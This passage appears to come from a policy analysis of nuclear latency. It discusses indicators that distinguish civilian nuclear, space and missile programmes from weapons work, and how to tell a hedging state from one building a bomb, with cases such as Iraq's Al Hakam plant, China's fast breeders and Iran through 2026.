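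Missing facilities are also hard to conceal. A government can hide a laboratory more easily than the lack of a fuel factory, because it would have no factory to show a visitor who asked to see one. Much of the evidence is public, so diplomats can discuss it without exposing intelligence sources.

A civilian nuclear program can have missing pieces for innocent reasons. A poor country may have a weak nuclear regulator because all its regulators are weak, and governments sometimes build prestige projects that make no commercial sense. Dalton and colleagues tolerate more false alarms than usual because they want the results to start a discussion with the state, not serve as the sole basis for punishing it. That tolerance is reasonable when a diplomat is requesting an explanation, but too high when a government is considering an air strike.

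### Published markers

Dalton and colleagues withhold some technical details, but they publish many markers for the nuclear fuel cycle. The table lists some of the main ones.

| Marker | Why it fits a civilian programme poorly |
|---|---|
| Enrichment above 20% | Power reactors normally use fuel enriched to 3 to 5% |
| Enrichment with no fuel fabrication | A reactor cannot use the uranium until somebody makes it into fuel |
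| Enrichment long before any reactor needs the fuel | Research should not require more than about 100 grams of low-enriched uranium |
| A national fuel cycle for fewer than ten power plants | The commercial case is weak |
| Large stocks of pure plutonium or enriched uranium | Most programmes have no need to store them |
| Large amounts of natural uranium irradiated only briefly | Power companies leave fuel in longer to get more energy from it, while short irradiation gives plutonium better suited to weapons |

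No marker proves a weapons programme. A state with eight reactors might build an enrichment plant because it fears foreign suppliers will cut it off, and uranium metal, another marker, has legal uses in conventional weapons. Levite and Dalton add that no treaty bans enrichment above 20% and that there seems to be no international consensus for one that would. An analyst can use the markers to decide where to ask for an explanation, which then has to pass the same checks.

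### Al Hakam and the growth media

A check on scale exposed a biological weapons plant in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and eliminate Iraq's biological, chemical and long-range missile programmes. Iraq described Al Hakam, a large fermentation plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad, as an animal feed factory. UNSCOM could not tell from the equipment whether this was true, because similar vessels can grow microbes for feed or for weapons.

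Inspectors made more progress with growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. They learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes in the late 1980s. Iraq said the media were for diagnosing infections in hospital laboratories. Its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted them almost two centuries, and the media keep for only a few years. Iraq had also bought the media in large drums, whereas hospitals buy small packs because the contents spoil soon after opening.

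About 17 tonnes of bacterial growth media were missing, and Iraq blamed much of the loss on riots after the war. UNSCOM reported its doubts to the Security Council in April 1995. That July, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam. It still denied having put them into weapons, but admitted this in August after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected. UNSCOM had the plant demolished in 1996.

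Conditions were unusually favourable for this check. Growth media have few large users, foreign suppliers had records of what they had sold, and hospital demand was easy to estimate. The inspectors also had powers that Iraq had been forced to accept after its defeat. Even so, the check took them four years, and their calculation showed what Iraq had produced but not whether it had filled any bombs.

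### Space launchers and ballistic missiles

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can be modified to carry a warhead to another continent. Space launchers and long-range missiles share much of their technology, including software for design, trajectory and guidance, so a space programme can be cover for a missile programme. Dalton and colleagues try to tell the two apart by what the vehicle does and by its context.

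Their performance markers include acceleration above 5 g, which they say exceeds commercial requirements, and a range above 2,000 kilometres, which they consider questionable for a conventional missile. Software that simulates re-entry is another marker, because a warhead has to survive re-entry and most satellites don't need to.

Another marker is the absence of things a civilian space programme would need. Satellites need ground stations to receive their signals, so a space programme without such stations looks unreasonable. Space launchers also need some propellant technologies that ballistic missiles do not, and a programme that lacks them was probably never aimed at orbit. Paying customers would expect evidence of reliability, commercial contracts and insurance.

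The insurance test is probably the weakest, since a government launching its own first satellite may see no reason to insure it. Receiving stations are better evidence, but a determined government could build a few for show. The rocket could also be a missile for conventional warheads. Carlson argues that ballistic missiles are so costly and inaccurate that developing them may well indicate an intention to carry highly destructive warheads, but that argument is weaker now that conventional missiles are more accurate. A failed civilian explanation for a rocket therefore points to a missile programme, but analysts need other evidence to connect the missile with a nuclear warhead.

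### Submarines and medical isotopes

Two civilian or permitted explanations for highly enriched uranium are difficult to dismiss because some navies fuel submarine reactors with it and some producers of medical isotopes irradiate small targets made from it. The NPT does not forbid the naval use, since a reactor is not an explosive, and a state may be able to withdraw the fuel from normal IAEA safeguards.

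Dalton and colleagues would scrutinize both explanations most closely, because low-enriched alternatives exist or are in development. French submarines already use low-enriched fuel, while American and British ones use highly enriched fuel. The analyst also has to establish that the requirement is real and that the quantity, timing and form of the uranium match it.

A claim that enriched uranium is for medical isotopes is fairly easy to test. The targets contain little uranium, so a large stockpile does not fit the explanation, and a genuine producer would have hospitals waiting for deliveries. Naval fuel is harder to judge because a submarine programme could justify a large amount. Navies are also secretive about legitimate reactors, so secrecy is weaker evidence here than it would be in a power programme. Better evidence would be a prototype reactor on land, a shipyard able to build the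 hull, and a factory making the fuel elements. The naval explanation fails if enriched uranium is accumulating many years before any of these exist.

### China's fast reactors

China already has nuclear weapons, so the question is whether its large civilian nuclear programme will also supply a larger arsenal. At Xiapu, on the coast of Fujian province, it has built two CFR-600 fast breeder reactors, each designed to generate about 600 megawatts of electricity. A breeder can produce more plutonium than it consumes, which helps a country get more energy from its uranium. But the plutonium that forms in the uranium blanket around the core is also well suited to warheads, and Dalton and colleagues list fast reactors with such blankets as an indicator.

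In its 2023 annual report on China's military, the Pentagon judged that China "probably will use" the breeders and reprocessing plants to make plutonium for weapons, according to The Washington Times (2024). The newspaper also quoted John Plumb, then an assistant secretary of defense, as telling Congress that "breeder reactors are for plutonium, and plutonium is for weapons". Plumb's statement does not test the civilian explanation, because plutonium is also the fuel that breeders are supposed to run on.

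The Pentagon's December 2025 report focuses on capability. It expects the two reactors to "reestablish China's ability to produce weapons-grade plutonium", according to *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026). This focus does not necessarily mean the Pentagon has abandoned its earlier judgements, since Korda explains that the report now omits many that still stand. The report described the first reactor as probably still in testing and the second as under construction. Zhang (2026), in *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor*, concludes that the second reactor probably began trial operation in autumn 2026, though China has not announced this. Thermal images from October are consistent with that conclusion, but the reactors share a cooling-water outlet, so the warm water alone cannot show which one is running.

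There is a serious case for the civilian explanation. The nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig told The Japan Times (2023) that it was "entirely possible" that the programme was purely civilian. China also has a plausible next step in the CFR1000, a 1,200-megawatt commercial fast reactor. The country's National Energy Administration reported in August 2026 that engineers had completed the reactor's standard design, according to TMTPost's *中国商用钠冷快堆CFR1000完成标准设计* (2026). A cover programme would probably lack a commercial successor, although a completed design costs much less than a reactor.

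The fuel supply fits the civilian explanation less well. China is building three reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, at Jinta in Gansu province. *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant* (Zhang, 2026) estimates that the first can separate about 2 tonnes of plutonium a year. Russia supplies the fuel for the first CFR-600 reactor. The second would need about 1 tonne of plutonium a year if it used Chinese plutonium fuel, so one plant could supply twice the demand. A second plant of the same size is complete and could already be running, which would bring the supply to four times the demand, and the third is still under construction. A factory at the site could turn most of the plutonium from two plants into fuel, but China would not yet have enough reactors to use it.

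The order of events raises a similar doubt. China's small experimental fast reactor was due to switch to plutonium fuel by 2015, but delays kept it on Russian uranium, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Is Russia Helping China Expand Its Nuclear Weapons Program*. Arms Control Wonk (2017) took a new Russian fuel contract as a sign that the reactor would go on using highly enriched uranium indefinitely. Meanwhile, China started building its second reprocessing plant about four years after the first but finished both at about the same time. China has thus sped up plutonium production while its use of plutonium in reactors has lagged behind.

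The type of plutonium complicates a military explanation of the surplus. Carlson puts the share of plutonium-239 at about 55% in ordinary spent power-reactor fuel, compared with at least 93% in weapons-grade plutonium. A weapons programme with a choice would prefer the weapons-grade plutonium that the breeders can make. The Institute for Science and International Security's *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons* estimates that one CFR-600 could produce 130 to 165 kilograms of it a year, enough for roughly 30 to 40 warheads at 4 kilograms each. The institute also considers an old military reactor that could make 160 to 200 kilograms, so China may have another source. The institute is unsure how much new plutonium China needs, because outsiders don't know the size of China's present stock or how many warheads it will build.

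Zhang thinks the third reprocessing plant will probably handle ordinary spent fuel but cannot rule out that it will process fuel from fast reactors. Evidence that the plant was separating plutonium from breeder blankets, and keeping that plutonium apart from the rest, would favour the military explanation much more strongly than the present surplus does.

China could reduce the doubt by publishing its figures. It last reported its civilian plutonium to the IAEA in 2017, when it declared 40.9 kilograms. Zhang estimates that a pilot plant has since raised the total to 4 or 5 tonnes, more than the roughly 3 tonnes in China's military stock. If the programme were purely civilian, China would lose little by resuming the reports. But secrecy is weaker evidence of a military purpose in China than in a state without nuclear weapons, because China is secretive about most things related to its arsenal.

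Enrichment is a separate route to weapons material. In *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, Zhang (2026) estimates that China's capacity will reach 15.4 million separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) a year by the end of 2026, about twice its 2020 level. Zhang compares this with the needs of China's power stations and concludes that the weapons build-up is probably one reason for the expansion, alongside nuclear power.

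The breeder programme is yellow on the firewall's colour scale. The reactors are part of a real energy plan, but plutonium production has run well ahead of it. The evidence supports the Pentagon's claim about China's future capability more strongly than its earlier claim about what China will probably do.

### How 3D printing could blur the test

The test depends on civilian and military production looking different, and new manufacturing methods can make them harder to tell apart. *Dual-use Distinguishability* (Volpe, 2019) examines 3D printing, which builds an object in layers from a digital file. Nuclear companies have explored using it to make reactor parts, and American weapons laboratories have adopted it.

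A traditional factory's moulds and special tools give clues to what it makes. A 3D printer can switch from one part to another without retooling, so an inspector who sees the machine learns less about its products. The design can also cross a border by email, leaving customs officers no shipment to examine. Volpe considers a case in which an inspector finds a file for printing a plutonium sphere on a civilian fuel company's computers. The company calls it an experiment. The NPT does not make clear whether the file would break the country's promise not to manufacture nuclear weapons.

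If peaceful programmes became harder to tell from military ones, states with peaceful programmes would have more trouble reassuring their neighbours, and states seeking weapons could hide their efforts more easily. Volpe expects that rivals would then be more likely to compete or even attack, but treats this as one of several possible outcomes. 3D printing may make no difference, since states have long been able to make centrifuge parts in simple workshops. It could even help inspectors, because printers with built-in sensors can record everything they make, and a state with a peaceful programme could share those records.

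3D printing mainly weakens checks on specification and on purchases of specialised tools. It weakens checks on scale and sequence less, because a country still needs a source of uranium or plutonium, and a printed fuel element still needs a reactor.

### The patient hedger

A hedger with enough time and money could pass the test by building a complete civilian programme that generates electricity. It would have a genuine regulator, genuine licences, commercial fuel companies and a sensible number of reactors. Some officials might value it partly as a route to a weapon, but nothing in the plants would show that.

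Japan is the usual example of nuclear hedging, although there is little public evidence that it has a plan to hedge. It has a large nuclear power industry, IAEA inspections and an independent regulator, and its space agency launches working satellites. Carlson describes its commitment against nuclear weapons as long-standing and strongly held, but notes that some Japanese politicians have spoken of keeping the fuel cycle to preserve a weapons option.

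Even Japan does not match the template perfectly. It owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, because it signed reprocessing contracts for a breeder programme that never grew as planned. In 2016 it decided to close Monju, its prototype breeder. The stock triggers one of the firewall's markers, but a failed energy plan explains it well. China's surplus could have a similar explanation, which is a reason not to give surplus plutonium alone too much weight.

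An enrichment plant that passes the scale test, because it is large enough to make commercial sense, can also bring a state much closer to a bomb than a plant too small to pass. Iran spoke in 2015 of a plant with a capacity of a million separative work units a year, 200 times what that year's nuclear agreement allowed. Carlson calculated that such a plant could cut the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one weapon from 12 months to as little as two days.

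Dalton and colleagues reply that the analyst should follow the programme over time. Their trial scoring algorithm scores a country's latent capability separately from how compatible its activities are with their stated purpose, so a peaceful programme can score high on both. The warning sign is a trend, such as yellow activities becoming more numerous or starting to connect with one another. A state seeking weapons must eventually move on to weaponization and militarization, which have far fewer civilian explanations. A state that avoids every indicator also gives up much of the progress it wanted.

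A genuine civilian programme can also restrain its owner. Volpe notes that states reassure others by accepting intrusive monitoring or depending on foreign suppliers. A hedger that has done both would risk its electricity supply if it broke its promises, so it has a stronger reason not to use the option, even if it built the reactors partly as a disguise.

This reply works well against a state that keeps moving towards a weapon, especially one that is still several years away. It works poorly when a state completes its civilian programme and stops, because there is then no trend to observe. If that state later decided to build a weapon, others might have only months of warning. Dalton and colleagues accept that a country with advanced latent capability deserves special attention even if its record is good.

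In Japan, the first sign of a change might be political. In 2025 the prime minister announced a review of the country's three non-nuclear principles, under which it does not possess, make or admit nuclear weapons. The announcement met opposition at home. Japan's reactors, rockets and plutonium would look the same whatever the review decided, at least until work on a weapon began.

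## Telling a hedge from a decision to build

Once the civilian explanation for a nuclear programme has failed, an analyst can usually conclude that the state wants at least the option of a weapon. Whether it has decided to make one is a separate question, and past cases don't justify assuming either answer. Whitlark and Mehta count 17 states that had latent capacity and, at some time, a weapons programme but never obtained weapons, and ten that did obtain them. More than a third of the states that got this far therefore went on to build weapons. An analyst who always guessed "hedge" would have been right in most cases but would have missed all ten states that built weapons, which were the cases that mattered most.

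### Kinds of hedger

The signs that a state is building depend on its strategy. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) distinguishes four: sprinting, hiding, sheltered pursuit and hedging. A sprinter is strong enough that nobody can stop it, like the Soviet Union in the 1940s. A hider works in secret and hopes to finish before others notice. A sheltered pursuer has a powerful friend that tolerates its programme, like Pakistan, which the United States could have stopped but chose not to while the Soviets were in Afghanistan (NDU Press, 2024). All three are building, but only hiders depend on secrecy, so an analyst who waits for signs of concealment could miss the other two.

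Narang's later book divides hedgers by what would make them go further toward a bomb. A technical hedger has much of the technology but no present reason to want a bomb. An insurance hedger worries that the ally it relies on will abandon it. A hard hedger is waiting only for agreement at home. The Arms Control Association's *Seeking the Bomb*, a review of the book, describes the hard hedger's position as "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never". MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* lists Argentina and Brazil as technical hedgers, Japan and Germany as insurance hedgers, and Sweden and Switzerland as hard hedgers.

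These categories help an analyst decide where to look for a change of course. For an insurance hedger, the withdrawal of an ally's troops may matter more than a new centrifuge hall. For a hard hedger, the first sign may be a shift in the balance between political factions.

Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, lists Narang's four criteria for a hard hedger: the state can produce weapons-grade material, has done theoretical work on weapons, is working on delivery vehicles, and has a mainstream debate about whether to seek the bomb. Brewer finds that Iran met all four between 2023 and 2025. But a builder would also meet at least the first three, so the criteria are better at separating hard hedgers from milder ones than from builders.

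### Technology, narrative and diplomacy

Bowen and Moran (2014), in *Iran's Nuclear Programme*, call hedging "nuclear latency with intent" and look for that intent in three places. The first is technical development, including whether the programme fits its civilian purpose, what the state has concealed, and whether the military is involved. The second is the national narrative, or how leaders describe the programme to their own people. The third is diplomacy, especially how the state responds to objections.

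The technical evidence from Iran was hard to reconcile with a purely civilian programme. Its only power reactor ran on Russian fuel, and a second was probably 10 to 15 years away. Buyers using front companies in Turkey had obtained 1,163 of the 1,767 valves that Iran wanted for a heavy-water reactor at Arak. Iranian leaders promoted a national narrative that foreign opposition was an attempt to deny the country technology, rights and status. This created broad agreement on enrichment but not on a bomb. In diplomacy, Iran repeatedly agreed to limits and then abandoned them. In 2009 it accepted in principle a plan to exchange low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel, but backed out after the president's rivals attacked it.

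Bowen and Moran conclude that Iran was hedging as much because of political constraints as by choice. Its leaders had made the nuclear programme too popular to give up, and had called it peaceful too often to turn it openly into a weapons programme.

The narrative is the most original part of this method, but a builder could easily imitate it. A government secretly making a bomb would also speak of its rights and stall. American officials were already suspicious of North Korea's reactor in 1985, but the country's drive for weapons became clear only as evidence accumulated over the next two decades, up to its nuclear test in 2006. A peaceful narrative is better evidence of restraint if breaking it would harm the government. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, reportedly issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, but Bowen and Moran point out that nobody had published the ruling and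 that it had no legislative force.

### What each explanation predicts

Many facts that rule out a civilian programme do little to show whether an actor is hedging or building. The table compares what hedging and building would each normally produce.

| Evidence | If the state is hedging | If the state is building | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock size | Enough for one or a few weapons | Enough for an arsenal, or growing towards it | Poorly, since a hedger may want a large stock for bargaining |
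| Weapon-specific parts | Studies, computer models and dual-use experiments | Manufacture and testing of components | Well, but outsiders rarely see it |
| Delivery systems | Missiles that also serve conventional forces | A warhead fitted to a particular missile | Poorly until that fitting begins |
| Militarization | Early plans at most | Units, storage sites and command procedures | Well when present |
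| Pace | Pauses and bursts that follow politics | Steady progress on a technical schedule | Fairly well over several years |
| Secrecy | Partial, because others must know of the option | High for a hider, lower for a sprinter | Only if the strategy is known |
| Reversibility | Steps the state can undo or trade away | Costs it can recover only by finishing | Fairly well |

A change in a single row can be misleading. Missile tests, for example, may accompany a nuclear build, a nuclear hedge or neither. The table is most useful when several rows change in the same direction at about the same time.

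### Why militarization is informative

A state with one nuclear device still lacks a nuclear force, which requires trained crews, guarded storage, maintenance, targeting plans, safety rules and checks on staff reliability. Such a force also needs a way for leaders to order the use of a weapon and to prevent anyone else from using it. None of this helps generate electricity, and a state that only wants an option can postpone most of it, so spending on it is better evidence of a decision to build than spending on more centrifuges.

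Militarization often begins years before the weapon exists because much of the work is slow and does not require the weapon. The US Army Air Forces began modifying B-29 bombers to carry atomic bombs in late 1943 and activated the unit that would drop them in December 1944. The first nuclear test came in July 1945, so a foreign analyst who had understood the purpose of the modified bombers would have had about a year and a half's warning.

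Some militarization has a conventional explanation. A hardened bunker can store ordinary missiles, and any army wants command posts that can survive an attack. The nuclear explanation becomes more likely if a missile unit has a separate chain of command, special guards and a storage site that ordinary ammunition does not need. Even this does not prove a decision to build, because a state at the nuclear threshold may have made some early preparations without making that decision.

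The absence of militarization is much weaker evidence of hedging than its presence is of a decision to build. India's political leaders kept the armed forces largely out of nuclear planning for years, so an analyst looking for nuclear units would have underestimated how far its scientists had got. Suppose outsiders would detect military preparations in 40% of builders and 5% of hedgers. Detecting them would multiply the odds of a build by eight, while failing to detect them would reduce the odds by only about a third.

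### Breakout time

Breakout time depends on how much enriched uranium the state has, how far it has enriched it, and how much more enrichment its centrifuges can do in a given time. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. The standard formula is

work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The table below shows the formula's results for enriching natural uranium to 90%, leaving 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste. The last column assumes that the state already has enough of the starting material and that its plant would need 12 months to enrich natural uranium all the way to 90%.

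| Starting material | Share of the work already done | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, about 0.7% | None | 12 months |
| 5% | 71% | 3.5 months |
| 20% | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 98% | Just over a week |

The early steps of enrichment take the most effort because they remove the most unwanted material. Natural uranium contains about 140 kilograms of uranium for every kilogram of uranium-235. That falls to 20 kilograms at 5% enrichment, 5 at 20%, and less than 2 at 60%. Each step's share of the effort changes by a few percentage points under other assumptions about the waste, but the early steps still take the most.

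Analysts can draw very different conclusions from the same stockpile. Bowen and Moran compare two assessments of the IAEA's February 2013 report on Iran. One included all of Iran's enriched uranium and found enough for about five warheads if it were enriched further. The other included only the 20% material still available for enrichment and found less than enough for one. Israeli officials had indicated that their red line was 240 kilograms of 20% uranium, which would have put Iran one to two months from having enough weapons-grade material for a bomb.

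Breakout time leaves out weaponization and militarization, and it usually assumes that the state uses known plants and that nothing goes wrong. A state could instead try to "sneak out" by using secret facilities to avoid a military response, which Levite and Dalton expect would generally take longer. They also warn that foreign experts tend to judge the remaining work by their own countries' practice, which may be decades old and reflect more concern for safety and reliability than a new nuclear state would have.

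The most important limit on inferring intent from breakout time is that the calculation starts from a decision to build, which the state may never take. A hedger also wants a short breakout time, because it makes the option to build more valuable. A fall from a year to a week shows that the state could build sooner, but a builder and a determined hedger would both have shortened the time.

### Iran from 2003 to 2024

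Iran had a covert weapons programme, Project Amad, which it halted in late 2003, according to Defense Priorities. Brewer attributes the halt to international pressure and the risk of a military attack. Before then, several indicators had pointed towards a decision to build. The IAEA later gathered evidence of explosives experiments that could apply to a nuclear weapon and of military organisations buying equipment for the suspected weapons projects. Iran said the explosives work had civilian and conventional military uses, but Bowen and Moran note that Iran gave no evidence for this.

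In 2007 a US National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by American intelligence agencies, concluded with "high confidence" that Iran had stopped its military nuclear work in 2003. This contradicted their 2005 estimate, and some European intelligence organisations disputed it. Iran continued its enrichment work, feeding uranium into centrifuges at Natanz from February 2007 and announcing in February 2010 that it had enriched uranium to about 20%. The centrifuge activity alone would have suggested steady progress towards a bomb. The evidence for a hedge was that Iran had stopped weapon-specific work while continuing dual-use work.

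The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left it in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching to 60%. No other state without nuclear weapons was enriching to that level, and Levite and Dalton find no plausible civilian purpose for the 60% uranium. It was therefore strong evidence against the civilian explanation, but it was less useful for telling whether Iran was hedging or building. Iran could have reached 90% with little more work, so its decision to stop at 60% suggested that its leaders still saw some value in holding back.

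Until mid-2024, US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not doing the key weapons-development work needed for a testable device. Iran also reduced its stock of near-weapons-grade uranium early that year, which Brewer interprets as an apparent attempt to lower tensions. Both suggested that Iran was hedging. In particular, a state building a weapon would have had little reason to give up uranium it would soon need.

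The evidence then became harder to interpret. The regional conflict badly weakened Iran's allies and missiles, which had been the other main parts of its deterrent. In July 2024, the American agencies dropped their statement about weapons-development activities. Brewer concludes that Iran was quietly advancing its weaponization work to shorten the time needed to build a bomb, while toning down its nuclear rhetoric and seeking diplomatic contacts. Weaponization work is the row of the table that best separates a hedge from a build, but this change was still consistent with a hedger that had begun to doubt whether it could use its option in time.

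### From the 2025 strikes to the present

In March 2025 the US intelligence community judged that Iran was not building a weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the programme suspended in 2003. Israel attacked in June, apparently after concluding that Iran was moving beyond the threshold. Levite and Dalton cite a Wall Street Journal report that American officials did not accept the intelligence behind Israel's case, although the United States joined the strikes later that month. The two governments largely agreed about the uranium but disagreed about what the weaponization work meant, and the size of the stock could not settle that disagreement.

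The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but cut off most of the evidence outsiders had relied on. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. That uranium would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA cannot establish how much remains, what form it is in or where it is.

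The United States and Israel began a broader war against Iran on 28 February 2026. In June, the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported that the agency had no information on Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. Later that month its director general, Rafael Grossi, predicted that inspections would resume under an interim agreement between the United States and Iran (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). In July, Grossi told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that the agency believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear facilities (*IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026). That is plausible, since moving the material would be risky, but no inspector has confirmed it.

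Inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites by 13 November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA is also concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The agency had planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began first. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is, its condition or whether it contains nuclear material.

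Iran's declaration of the plant fits a hedge better than a hidden build, because a country hiding a build would have had no reason to mention the plant. Its later refusal of access is more ambiguous, because a builder would keep inspectors out to conceal its work, but a hedger might also do so to protect its remaining uranium from another attack or to have something to trade. A complete refusal before the strikes would have been a much stronger sign of a build, because Iran would have had fewer other reasons for it.

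Iranian officials have said they are determined to keep what they have gained but go no further, while hardliners have called for a bomb. The attacks may lead Iran's leaders to conclude that stopping short left them exposed, or that another attempt would bring another war. The public evidence supports a judgement that Iran was hedging until at least mid-2024 and had not clearly decided to build by June 2025. It does not support a confident judgement about what Iran has decided since.

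### South Africa, India and Taiwan

South Africa's test site in the Kalahari was an unusually clear sign of work towards an explosive device, since neither a power programme nor an enrichment plant needs a test site. Pressure from the Soviet Union and the United States stopped the visible activity, and South Africa did not carry out a test. But it continued the programme in secret, crossed the threshold fairly quickly and eventually built six bombs. An analyst who then took the quiet test site as evidence of a hedge would have been wrong.

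India gave a much stronger demonstration of capability with its 1974 nuclear explosion, which it called peaceful, but it then remained near the threshold for well over a decade before it began to make weapons. In the 1990s it probably kept the components separate, so that it could assemble a weapon within hours or days. It tested again in 1998 and declared itself a nuclear weapon state. The later production of weapon components would have been better evidence of a decision to build than the 1974 explosion, but it was much harder to see.

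The cases of India and South Africa are difficult to explain with a single scale of technical progress. In 1977 South Africa had less capability than India but was moving faster towards a weapon. An analyst would have ranked their intentions more accurately by looking at pace and weapon-specific work than at what each had achieved.

Taiwan came closer to an openly stated hedge, at least in its internal discussions. Levite and Dalton report that its officials said explicitly in the 1970s and 1980s that they wanted to reach the threshold. The institute that did much of the nuclear research had begun as part of Taiwan's military research establishment, which outsiders could have taken as evidence of a build. Part of the deciding evidence came from Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at the institute who had been passing information to the CIA. He left for the United States in 1988, and American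 pressure then led Taiwan to shut down its main research reactor. Taiwan never built a weapon, but that does not prove it would have stopped at the threshold without American intervention.

### South Korea and Poland

Several American allies are now discussing nuclear options in public. South Korean lawmakers launched a forum on potential nuclear armament in July 2024. Many politicians and some former officials want what they call "nuclear latency", although deliberately developing the capability to make weapons would be hedging. In February 2026 the Polish president, Karol Nawrocki, called for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential".

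These statements fit Narang's description of insurance hedging because they come from doubts about American protection. They are not evidence that either state is building. South Korea has a large nuclear industry and advanced missiles, but the United States has not given it the same permission to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel that Japan received in 1988. Poland has no enrichment or reprocessing plant, and Nawrocki's phrase could also refer to a greater role in sharing allied weapons.

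A state may talk about building a bomb to get a better guarantee from an ally. According to Whitlark and Mehta, West Germany won better terms from Washington for forgoing the bomb during the Cold War because it already had the latent capacity to build one. For South Korea, a more informative sign of hedging than such talk would be a push for enrichment or reprocessing on a scale that its reactors could not justify. For Poland, it would be the start of any enrichment or reprocessing programme. Evidence that either state was building a bomb would have to come later, from weapon components or military preparations.

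### When the same evidence fits both

Close to the nuclear threshold, a hedger and a builder may have the same uranium, missiles and even weapon designs, so finding more of these does little to distinguish them. A state with enough material for ten bombs has a more valuable option than one with enough for two, but it has not necessarily decided to build any.

One response is to look for steps the state could take but has not. Suppose that a builder with uranium enriched to 60% has a 10% chance each month of moving to 90%, while a hedger never would. A year without that step would multiply the odds that the state is building by 0.9¹², or about 0.28. Four years would reduce them to less than 1% of their original value. On these assumptions, Iran's long stay at 60% was strong evidence against a decision to build.

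The assumptions may be wrong, because a careful builder would leave the most visible step until last. It could complete the weapon design and the non-nuclear parts in secret, and enrich the uranium to 90% only when everything else was ready. That final enrichment might take little more than a week, so there would be no advantage in doing it early. Such a builder would show the same restraint as a hedger for years, and the absence of 90% uranium would be almost no help in telling them apart.

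The opposite order is also possible. In 1972 the political scientist George Quester noted that a state might accumulate plutonium before designing any bombs, so that it could honestly deny working on them. Bowen and Moran use this to argue that analysts should assess a state's political capacity to break its commitments as carefully as its physical capability. An analyst therefore has to ask which step the state is holding back from, and whether a builder would already have taken it.

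Manufacturing weapon components separates building from hedging better than enrichment does. Levite and Dalton treat a state as having arguably passed the threshold once it has produced fissile cores and weapon components, even if it has not assembled them. A hedger has good reason to stop before that point, because going further would gain it little time and make a weapons programme much harder to deny. The line is fairly clear in principle, but weapons work is easy to hide, so an outsider may not see the state cross it.

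### When a hedger wants others to see

A hidden option cannot deter anyone or win concessions. Hedgers may therefore advertise capabilities that a builder would hide. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared the requirements of a bomb to the parts of a car and suggested that Iran had made them. A state can also use IAEA reports this way, because a threat to use a uranium stock is more believable when inspectors have confirmed its size. Under a definition by Levite that Bowen and Moran quote, a hedger may only appear to maintain a weapons option, so some of what it displays may be bluff.

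Scholars disagree about whether this kind of deterrence works. The theorist Kenneth Waltz called a latent arsenal "at best a shaky deterrent". Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that states with nuclear latency were less likely to become targets in disputes, while Mehta and Whitlark concluded that latency brought greater risks. According to Brewer, Fuhrmann has identified three forms of deterrence: a state may threaten to build a weapon, threaten to build one and use it later, or leave an enemy unsure whether it already has one.

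Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, gives three conditions for latent deterrence to succeed. The state must be able to make fissile material and to reassure others that it is not determined to arm, and it must have enough at stake for its threat to be credible. Fuhrmann considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed, because few foreign observers think they are running secret weapons programmes.

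Iran tested the theory under harsher conditions. During the conflict that began in October 2023, its officials threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if others crossed certain red lines. In *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Brewer finds that the nuclear programme seems to have helped at first by discouraging a stronger American response to attacks by Iran's allies and a tougher diplomatic campaign. It later failed to prevent Israeli and American strikes on Iran itself. Brewer expects no country to see Iran as a successful case to copy.

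Brewer thinks Iran arguably met Fuhrmann's conditions, so its failure counts against the theory. Much depends on the second condition. Iran had no open weapons programme, but its history of concealment and large stock of uranium with no civilian purpose made its promises not to build hard to believe. Tristan Volpe, another scholar of latency, argues that bargaining works best when a state has only just become able to produce fissile material. Its threats are hard to believe if it has less capability than that, and its promises of restraint are hard to believe if it has much more. On that view, Iran had too much capability for its restraint to reassure anyone.

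Openly displaying a capability is modest evidence of a hedge, because a state hiding a decision to build would avoid it. A state that becomes quieter is harder to interpret. Iran spoke loudly about its capability in early 2024 and more quietly later that year. A state that had decided to build might do that, but so might a hedger that had begun to fear an attack. Brewer favours fear in Iran's case, partly because Iran was also making diplomatic overtures. Those overtures would also have suited a builder that needed more time, so the change of tone was a reason to look harder for weapon components and military preparations, which could still help distinguish a builder from a hedger.

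## Combining indicators into a probability

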